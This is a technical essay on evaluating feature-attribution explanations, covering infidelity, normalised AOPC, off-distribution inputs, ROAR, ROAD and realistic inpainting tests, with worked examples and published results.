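Infidelity is unusually helpful for the blame problem because one can calculate the best score that any attribution could have got. Write $M=E[II^\top]$ and expand the square:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\phi^\top M\phi-2\,\phi^\top E[ID]+E[D^2].$$

This is smallest where its gradient is zero, at $M\phi^*=E[ID]$. If $M$ is invertible, the best attribution is therefore

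$$\phi^*=E[II^\top]^{-1}\,E[ID].$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit of the output changes to the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in terms of integrated gradients, and the split worked out here follows from their proposition.

The error of any attribution $\phi$ is the error of $\phi^*$ plus a correction:

$$I^\top\phi-D=(I^\top\phi^*-D)+I^\top(\phi-\phi^*).$$

Squaring and averaging gives two squared terms and a cross term, $2(\phi-\phi^*)^\top E[I(I^\top\phi^*-D)]$. The expectation in the cross term equals $M\phi^*-E[ID]$, which is zero by the definition of $\phi^*$. So

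$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\underbrace{\text{INFD}(\phi^*)}_{\text{model's part}}+\underbrace{(\phi-\phi^*)^\top M\,(\phi-\phi^*)}_{\text{explanation's part}}.$$

The model's part of the error is what remains even with the best possible attribution. It comes from non-additivity, meaning that the output changes under the chosen perturbations are not sums of one fixed effect per feature, so no list of one number per feature can predict them all. The explanation's part is the distance between its attribution and the best one. The matrix $M$ weights this distance so that mistakes count more on features that the test perturbs often or by large amounts.

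Consider the larger-of-two model at (1,1) again. The test removes feature 1, feature 2 or both, each with probability 1/3. The output changes are 0, 0 and 1, so

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad E[ID]=\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi^*=\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best attribution is off by 1/3 on each of the three removals, so its infidelity is 1/9. SHAP's attribution of (1/2, 1/2) is exactly right when both features are removed but off by 1/2 when only one is removed, so its infidelity is 1/6.

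| Attribution | Infidelity | Model's part | Explanation's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| LIME with a narrow neighbourhood, (1/5, 1/5) | 11/75 ≈ 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| SHAP, (1/2, 1/2) | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.111 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| No credit to either, (0, 0) | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| All credit to feature 1, (1, 0) | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

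Two-thirds of SHAP's infidelity is therefore unavoidable for this model and this test, which a reader could not tell from the score of 1/6 alone.

### Whether the explanation's part is an error

It is tempting to blame the explainer for the remaining 1/18, but that would be too quick. SHAP's attributions must add up to the full change of 1, and the best attribution for this test adds up to only 2/3. Whether SHAP comes out as best depends on how often the test removes both features together. Suppose it does so $w$ times as often as it removes each feature alone. The best attribution then gives each feature

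$$\frac{w}{1+2w}.$$

If the test never removes both, the best attribution is (0, 0), the leave-one-out answer. If it removes both a third as often as each one alone, the best attribution is (1/5, 1/5), which is exactly what LIME gave with the narrow neighbourhood. As $w$ grows without limit, the best attribution approaches SHAP's (1/2, 1/2). SHAP's own weighting is this limiting case. For a model with $d$ features, it gives each removal of $s$ features a weight proportional to

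$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

which is infinite when $s=d$. The infinite weight forces the attributions to sum to the full change. Under that weighting the explanation's part of SHAP's infidelity is zero.

Yeh and colleagues prove several general results of this kind. Each choice of perturbations makes a different explainer optimal:

- If the test always moves the whole input to the baseline, every attribution that adds up to the full change is optimal, which includes integrated gradients.
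- If it changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the optimum is the gradient.
- If it sets one feature at a time to zero, the optimum is occlusion, another name for leave-one-out.
- If it removes sets of features with SHAP's weights, the optimum is the Shapley value.

These results were meant to unify the field, and they do. But they also mean that infidelity penalises an explainer for describing something other than what the test measures. The part of the score due to the explanation is an error only if the explainer was supposed to predict the output changes that the tester chose to measure.

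The model's part also depends on the perturbations. When the test removes only one feature at a time, the model's part is zero for the larger-of-two model, because the attribution (0, 0) exactly predicts the effect of each removal. SHAP's infidelity on that test is 1/4, and all of it is the explanation's part, even though the model and SHAP's attribution are the same as before. So the split assigns fault only relative to a particular test, and someone has to justify the choice of test.

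Shanklin and colleagues discuss a case where the justification has practical consequences. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But fixing either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, compared with 3 for fixing late payments. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

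A test that removes one factor at a time would detect this. If each removal is equally likely, SHAP's infidelity is 2, all of it due to the explanation, and the best attribution is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). This attribution suits an applicant looking for something to fix, though its values add up to 13.5 and the whole difference is only 9.5. But single removals are not always better. Shanklin and colleagues point out that such tests give no credit to either of two factors when each is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the larger-of-two model.

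### The split on real networks

Yeh and colleagues calculated the best attribution for image networks, so their published results allow a rough version of the split. They perturbed images by removing random square patches rather than scattered pixels, because an image loses hardly any information when a few scattered pixels are missing. They drew 20,000 samples to estimate the best attribution and averaged the scores over 50 images. Before scoring, they rescaled every explanation to fit as well as possible, so getting the overall size wrong didn't worsen any explainer's score.

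| Infidelity | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |

By subtraction, the explanation's part of the infidelity for SHAP is about 0.74 on the digits and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients it is about 1.4 and 13.8. Most of the infidelity on both datasets therefore comes from the explanation, and the model's non-additivity isn't enough to account for it. The explainers may still have been computing something other than what the test measured, and for SHAP there is direct evidence of this. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the perturbations that match SHAP, it had the lowest infidelity of all.

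They also checked whether infidelity agrees with what people can learn from an explanation. They trained two networks to classify captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed whether the network was using the picture or the caption.

| Explainer | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
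| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Best attribution | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, but random guessing would give 50% and there were only 32 guesses per explainer, so the first three rows provide almost no evidence. The last row is impressive but a special case. The perturbations for that attribution removed either the left or the right half of the image, one of which held the picture and the other the caption, so the experimenters had built the two possible answers into the explainer. The result is good evidence that low infidelity is useful when the perturbations match the user's question, but weak evidence about infidelity with generic perturbations.

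### Why raw scores don't compare across models

Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so doubling every output multiplies it by four. Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 16.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean the method is 67 times more faithful on ImageNet. The best attribution's infidelity also fell, from 2.27 to 0.04. That part is due to the model, and on both datasets it is roughly a sixth of integrated gradients' infidelity.

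The same issue affects comparisons between two networks trained for one task. Yeh and colleagues trained a second digit network adversarially, on inputs altered to mislead it, and SHAP's infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14. They present such drops as evidence that adversarial training leads to more faithful explanations. However, the infidelity of the best attribution also fell, from 0.46 to 0.06. It made up about 40% of SHAP's score on both networks, so SHAP did about as well as before relative to what was achievable. The drop came mostly from the change in the network, which became easier to describe or simply less responsive to the missing patches. One could allow for differences in responsiveness by dividing infidelity by $E[D^2]$, the score of an attribution that gives every feature zero.

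Scores that use only the ranking have the same weakness. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four explainers on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and wrote that the values were better for ResNet50, as expected from the better classifier. This is true of insertion, where the RISE explainer scored 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16. But on deletion, where lower is better, all four explainers did better on VGG16, with RISE scoring 0.098 against 0.108. Using the raw scores to measure how explainable a network is would therefore favor ResNet50 on insertion and VGG16 on deletion.

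Samek and colleagues also suggested using AOPC to judge the networks themselves, because it rose along with accuracy while a network was training. They reasoned that a well-trained network picks out the relevant structures in an image, so its heatmaps are more meaningful. That may be right, but AOPC can also rise without the heatmaps getting more accurate. If the model's score is a probability, it cannot fall by more than its starting value, so a network that becomes more confident during training has more probability to lose.

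Comparing datasets is equally risky. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets. One of their two faithfulness scores, selectivity, removes features in order of importance, much as deletion does. They conclude that a dataset's complexity and feature distribution seem to affect the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy does. To the extent that this conclusion rests on selectivity, it may instead reflect how many features the models rely on, because models that rely on many features will produce worse selectivity even when the explanations are perfect.

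Comparing explainers on a single model and dataset avoids these difficulties. For example, *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) compares its new method with LIME and SHAP by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using one model for each of two medical datasets. But even the explainer that does best in such a comparison may be far from the best possible score.

### Normalised AOPC

*Normalized AOPC* proposes a repair that addresses both problems. The idea is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking of the features could get for a given model and input, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

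$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}.$$

(The equation printed in the paper has the highest value in the numerator as well, but its algorithm uses the lowest, as here.)

The paper shows why normalisation helps with two linear models whose correct attributions get unequal raw scores. Both models have four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The first has coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. If the tester removes the features in the correct order of importance, the output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model has coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.90. The lowest possible averages are 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. After normalisation, both explanations score 1.

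The highest achievable AOPC differs even more between real language models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. The paper lists eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared raw AOPC across models, some to argue that a new training method makes models more explainable.

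To find out how much this matters, the paper scored eight explainers on twelve language models and compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings of models, the correlations went as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness, on a dataset of news articles, and 0.43 for sufficiency, on film reviews. For rankings of explainers, they were between 0.81 and 0.99. Explainer rankings were bound to be more stable, because the highest and lowest possible values for any one input are the same for every explainer. Normalisation therefore can't change the order of explainers on a single input, only the order of their averages over many inputs. This means the stability doesn't confirm that the original ranking of explainers was right.

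The main drawback is the amount of computation. With $N$ words there are $N!$ possible rankings, so an exact search is feasible only for very short texts. The paper instead uses beam search, an approximation that builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the best $B$ partial rankings at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With $B=5$, a text of 100 words took around a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and one of 512 words took about ten minutes. $B=5$ was enough for four of the five datasets, but the news articles needed $B=1000$, although they were fairly short. The paper suggests that some of their words may matter only in combination, so a search that discards unpromising partial rankings misses the best full ones. When that happens, the estimate of the highest value is too low and explanations look better than they are.

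Normalisation does not remove every difference between models. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explainer had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another, and the other explainers also scored lower on the second model. The paper suggests that how the second model processes text fits badly with assumptions most explainers make, such as treating features as independent, but it does not test this. Even if the suggestion is correct, it's reasonable to hold the explainers responsible, because the search found rankings that scored much better for the same model and texts.

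The larger-of-two model shows a different limitation. At (1,1), whichever feature is removed first, the output falls by 0 and then by 1. Every ranking therefore has an AOPC of 1/2, so the highest and lowest values are equal and the normalised score is zero divided by zero. This is arguably the right result, since neither ranking is better. But unlike infidelity, a score based on rankings cannot distinguish an attribution of (1/2, 1/2) from one of (100, −100).

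The highest value may also not belong to the most faithful explanation, because the search looks only for the ranking that makes the output fall fastest. If deleting certain words produces garbled text to which the model responds erratically, the search will use those deletions to lower the output. An explainer that correctly describes the model's behaviour on ordinary sentences will then score below the highest value.

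## Unfamiliar inputs and the attempts to avoid them

Removing features nearly always creates an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the model's training data. Examples include a sentence with words missing, a photograph with a grey square in the middle, and a loan applicant with a combination of values that no real person has. Training never corrected the model's outputs on inputs like these, so the outputs can be almost anything.

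Unfamiliar inputs can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs got 63.53% right, so the drop did not prove that the missing pixels were essential. Most of the information was still there, but the first network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on photographs like that.

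Unfamiliar inputs make comparisons between explainers unreliable because they don't lower every explainer's score equally. Each explainer picks different features for removal and so produces different unfamiliar inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, averages a network's gradients over several noisy copies of an image. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found that it ranked first on three networks when the test deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour. When the test replaced the pixels with realistic content, SmoothGrad lost first place on all three, although the networks and the explanations were the same.

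### A reversed ranking

The larger-of-two model shows how this happens. Suppose its training data contained only (0,0), with the answer 0, and (1,1), with the answer 1. The maximum fits these data perfectly, but so do the minimum, the average and either feature alone, so the data don't determine the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). Suppose the trained model returns 1 at (1,0), as the maximum would, but 0.2 at (0,1).

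We now explain the prediction at (1,1) and compute infidelity as before, with three equally likely removals and a baseline of (0,0). Removing feature 1 produces the input (0,1), so the output falls by 0.8 instead of 0. Removing feature 2 still leaves the output unchanged, and removing both features still lowers it by 1. An attribution of (1/2, 1/2) is off by 0.3, 0.5 and 0 on these removals, so its infidelity is (0.09 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.113. An attribution of (1, 0) is off only on the first removal, by 0.2, so its infidelity is 0.04/3 ≈ 0.013.

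| Attribution | Infidelity for the true maximum | Infidelity with 0.2 at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit, (1/2, 1/2) | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| All credit to feature 1, (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.013 |
| All credit to feature 2, (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.547 |

Equal credit used to have half the infidelity of the attribution (1, 0), and now it has more than eight times as much, though the model's outputs at the two training inputs haven't changed. If a second training run had put the odd value at the input (1, 0) instead, giving all the credit to feature 2 would have had the lowest infidelity.

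Splitting infidelity into a model's part and an explanation's part doesn't reveal the problem. The best attribution is now about (0.87, 0.07), with an infidelity of only 0.004, so the explanation's part makes up 96% of the infidelity score for equal credit. A reader who trusted the split would blame the explainer even more confidently than before.

SHAP would do well here. It also runs the model on (0,1), so its attribution moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (0.9, 0.1), with an infidelity of 0.007. An explainer gets a better score for relying on the same odd output as the test than for ignoring it.

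Real networks have the same kind of gap in their training. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-feature classifier whose decision boundary is sensible where there are data but largely arbitrary elsewhere, where it depends on factors such as the random starting weights. Setting one feature to zero moves half the points across the arbitrary part of the boundary, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The feature looks essential even though the other one is enough to separate the classes. Networks with hand-set weights, covered in a later section, make it possible to measure how much unfamiliar inputs distort these scores.

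### Whether the odd output counts

The second column of infidelities may not be wrong, since the model does return 0.2 at (0,1). Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that it is clear why a given model's confidence fell, because the tester replaced some features and this model responded in this way. The question of what it would have done if the altered input had been familiar is about a different model with different training. On this reading, the odd output is a fact about the function, and (1, 0) describes the function better than equal credit does. Such facts should matter to anyone who expects missing values in real use or attackers who send strange inputs.

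But most people who ask for an explanation want to know what the model has learned to treat as evidence, and the 0.2 is irrelevant to that. Hase and colleagues take this view. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys something other than what people expect it to. Their example is a language model that classifies the sentiment of single words. The tester removes the word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it comes from the model's earlier training, its settings and the random seed. Every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for the mask, and hardly anyone who reads that "dreadful" was important would guess that the number depends on the seed.

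*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* turns the second reading into a principle: if a model's outputs change only on unrealistic inputs, the score of an explanation for a realistic input should stay the same. This principle can exclude the evidence needed to tell which features a model uses. In the training data for the larger-of-two model, the two features always agree, so only the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs could show which one it uses.

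I think neither reading is right for every purpose, but a tester has to choose one before deciding whether the explainer or the model is at fault. Most repairs assume the second reading. Some change the model, some change the filled-in values, and others change the whole procedure.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues changed the model. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

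1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each version, five times over, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explainer. The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so such images are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

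The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking listed the 12 useless features as the most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

On three datasets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement. Two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

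However, ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that was explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the score is still meaningful. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carry the same information. In the larger-of-two data, a new model trained without feature 1 can get the answer from feature 2, and vice versa. Its accuracy stays at 100% whichever feature the explanation ranks first, so every ranking gets the same bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop once the last redundant copy is gone. This would show that the information was redundant, but not which copy the original network used.

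A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than they suggest. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two coin flips, where the label is the first coin. An explainer that always picks the first coin, without looking at any model, gets a perfect ROAR score, because the retrained model does no better than chance once that coin is removed. Suppose the original model relied on the second coin instead. An explainer that correctly picked the second coin would get the worst possible score. ROAR therefore scores an explainer on whether it finds what is informative in the data, which matches what the model uses only if the model has learned well.

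### Information in the shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another fault in ROAR. In its hypothetical example, a network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes it, but the retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score.

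They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels provide about the class once the mask is known, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third term would cancel the second if nobody could recognise the mask from the altered image. But if every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to see, so the third term is zero and the score includes all the class information in the mask.

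Rong and colleagues measured how much information about the class leaks through the masks by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With masks from one explainer, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Qin and colleagues report a case in which an explainer and a new classifier were trained together. The classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, because the explainer had learned to encode the answer in the pixel's position.

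Rong and colleagues' repair is to fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours by 1/6 and diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot learn to spot the averages.

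One check ranked explainers twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The two rankings should agree. With a fixed colour and retraining, their rank correlation was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Retraining also stopped making much difference. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. More importantly for the blame problem, ROAD tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

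Agreement between two orders is a good sign, but two tests can agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues found evidence of such a bias when they ran ROAR on bird photographs with two ways of choosing pixels that didn't use the network. One removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
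|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Accuracy after removing one rectangle | 66% | 28% | 5% |

The rectangle scores much better on ROAR as an explanation. Neither explanation uses any information about the network, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. A network can guess a scattered missing pixel from those around it, but not the contents of a large gap.

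They also blurred the attributions of real explainers before running the tests, which makes the highlighted pixels clump together. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They prove that blurring can't add information about the network, but it can still make a noisy estimate more accurate, so the better scores don't necessarily show a fault in the tests. The counts also don't measure how large the improvements were. Greater accuracy can't explain the rectangle's result, though. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other explainers removed scattered pixels. Part of the success of these two explainers in 2018 may have come from the shape of their masks.

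ROAD predictably has the same bias, because averaging neighbours nearly restores a removed pixel when the removed pixels are scattered. Qin and colleagues add that the filling doesn't work when very few pixels remain. The filling also has no obvious equivalent for tables, where adjacent columns may be unrelated, such as income and phone number.

### Training a model to accept gaps

One way to make inputs with missing features familiar to a model is to include them in its training. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Because no explainer chooses the words, the model can't learn how a particular explainer's choices signal the label. The extra training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing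 words by up to 22.9 points.

Scores changed a lot too. The table shows sufficiency (lower is better) on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The explainer Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Random search tries many random selections and keeps the one that scores best.

| Explainer | Ordinary models | Models trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
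| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary models and loses to it on the others, and both differences are well outside the margins of error. The two columns describe different models, which may have learned different reasons for their predictions, so this isn't quite the reversal from the worked example. In the last row, a score below zero means that a few words made the ordinary models more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that strange inputs easily push a model's confidence to an extreme, so a search will find some that do. This supports the earlier worry about the search behind normalised AOPC.

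In the larger-of-two example, the extra training would add copies of (1,1) with one feature set to zero and the answer kept at 1. The new model would return 1 at both (0,1) and (1,0), which makes it the true maximum on all four inputs, and equal credit would again beat a credit split of (1, 0). But the training would have replaced the first model's output of 0.2 at (0,1) with an answer chosen by the developer, so it wouldn't show how the first model treats that input. That is fine if the developer then uses the new model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge explanations of the old one.

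Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, accept this limit and propose building models for the purpose. In half of each training batch, they hide a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. They then check whether texts with hidden words have become familiar to the model by comparing its internal activity on test texts with its activity on other masked texts. They note that this check can find evidence that an input is unfamiliar but can't prove that it is familiar. The method tests the deployed model itself, without retraining for each explainer. To deal with redundancy, they recompute the explanation after each round of removals, so that a word carrying the same information as a removed word can rise in the ranking.

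They found that explainers that hide words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This may well be true, but the test also hides words, and Ju and colleagues had already shown that explainers tend to score better on tests that resemble their own method.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to existing models. It fine-tunes a copy of the model, or trains it a little further, on inputs with random parts missing. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-ranked features, but never more than the fine-tuning removed. Suppose an image has 100 patches, the fine-tuning hid up to 10 of them, and an explanation highlights 40. The test hides at most 10 of those 40 at a time and averages the results over many random draws. A second score does the same for the patches the explanation doesn't highlight.

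F-Fidelity checks its test in a clever way, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer so that the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. It recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. Ordinary removal sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that agreed with the known answer. Still, ranking noisy versions of one explainer is easier than comparing two explainers that fail in different ways. The cap also controls only how much of the input is missing. Removing ten patches from one compact object leaves a different kind of hole from removing ten patches scattered over the image, and fine-tuning on random removals rarely produces the first kind.

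The larger limitation is that the test computes the score on the fine-tuned copy. If fine-tuning changed which features the model relies on, a faithful explanation of the original could get a bad score, and nothing in the result would show that fine-tuning was the cause. Hase and colleagues had raised the same objection in 2021 to tests that use a separate evaluation model.

### Painting in something realistic

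Cohen and colleagues make the altered images look real without changing the model. They use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text and can repaint part of a photograph. Suppose a classifier's first choice for a photograph is "tabby cat" and its second is "fox". The test repaints the patches that the explanation ranks highest, with "fox" as the instruction, and runs the classifier again. The change counts in the explanation's favor only if the classifier's first choice is now "fox". Switches to unrelated answers such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", which cruder fillings produced, don't count. The test repeats this with 10% to 50% of the image repainted, because beyond that the generator can add another object.

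Asking for a particular second class also avoids the problem that a generator instructed only to be realistic would often paint the cat back in, so that the test would have removed nothing.

To compare their test with older ones, they included random attributions as a control. The numbers below give the average gap between real explainers and the random control, after rescaling each test's results to a range of 0 to 1. ViT is a transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks.

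| How the test alters the pixels | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | **0.59** |
| Uses the average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repaints them | **0.49** | **0.55** | **0.69** | 0.57 |

A test is useless if explainers score no differently from random numbers on it, so the low values are a serious problem for the older tests. High values are harder to interpret. Stable Diffusion is poor at repainting isolated pixels, which is why the test uses patches. If an explanation highlights scattered places, the generator has no area large enough to paint a fox, so the explanation may fail even if it is faithful. Random attributions are about as scattered as possible, so they may fail for this reason too. This could also explain why SmoothGrad, whose attributions are scattered, no longer ranks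 first. Cohen and colleagues instead argue that scattered holes disrupted the classifiers in the older tests and gave SmoothGrad undeserved wins, but their results fit both explanations.

The test also multiplies each success by a weight. This weight is the share of the top pixels in the explanation of the *repainted* image that lie either in the repainted area or where the explainer had already marked evidence for a fox. It is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the switch, but it relies on the explainer being tested, so an explainer that returned the same attribution for every image would always get the full weight.

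In a study with 22 people, participants strongly preferred the explanations that the test ranked highest to those that the older tests ranked highest. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that a test can give high scores to explanations that are both faithful and plausible. The preference is direct evidence only of plausibility, since people can't tell from a photograph what the classifier used.

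The test is also slow, and it covers only explanations of the classifier's first choice. The generator could reliably draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for the ResNet and VGG tests, and 704 for ViT, so the test skips photographs whose second class is not among them. For the blame problem, the main drawback is that a bad score can now also result from the generator drawing the second class badly.

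Filling gaps with realistic words doesn't always disrupt a model less than cruder methods do. When Hase and colleagues removed random words and averaged the predictions over likely replacements from a language model, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best crude method. A plausible but wrong word can mislead a classifier, whereas a gap only removes evidence.

### Using only real data

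*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a test, called AXE, that creates no artificial inputs at all. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* applies it to tables of data and models with yes-or-no outputs. To score the explanation of one prediction:

1. Take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the $k$ data points closest to the input on those features alone, ignoring all the others.
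3. Predict the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those neighbours.

If the explanation names the features that the output depends on, inputs that match on those features should have the same output. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right.

In one example, the data form four clusters centred on (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2), and the model returns 1 when the first feature is positive. For the input (2,2), points with a similar first feature nearly all have an output of 1, so an explanation that names this feature scores about 1. Points with a similar second feature come equally from both sides of the model's boundary, so an explanation that names that feature scores about 0.5. PGI, which adds noise to the named feature, gives both explanations 0 until the noise is large enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the noisy points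 do not resemble the real data.

For all ten adversarial models that had often fooled PGI and PGU, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher (at least 0.955) than those that named a harmless one (at most 0.765). These models use race or gender on real data but switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. AXE never creates such inputs, so it doesn't trigger the switch. The setting suits AXE perfectly, since the output on real data depends on a single attribute, and neighbours who share that attribute will almost always share the output. The procedure as printed also has a small flaw. It leaves the input among its own possible neighbours, so with $k=1$ and no ties, every explanation would get a perfect score.

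The serious weakness of restricting a test to the data is that features can be correlated. Suppose again that the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), and that the model returns the first feature and ignores the second. Neighbours that match on the second feature also match on the first, so an explanation that names only the second feature gets a perfect score. That explanation is wrong, but no test restricted to these data could detect the error, because a model that returns the second feature would give the same outputs on them.

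In lending data, postcode may be a close stand-in for race. If a model decides by race alone, an explanation that names postcode could score almost as well under AXE as one that names race. So AXE catches the known attack, but someone could still hide discrimination from it by naming a feature closely correlated with the protected one. Changing the postcode while keeping race fixed would show that the model ignores postcode, but many of the resulting applicants would be unlike any in the data.

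## Scoring an explanation by how stable it is

To test stability, the tester explains a prediction, changes the input slightly without removing any of it, explains the new prediction and compares the two explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, motivate this with two patients who have the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis from a model. A clinician would expect the model to have relied on much the same factors for both. If the explanations differ a lot, the explainer may be unreliable, the model may have relied on different factors for the two patients, or the clinician's expectation may be wrong.

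### The two main scores

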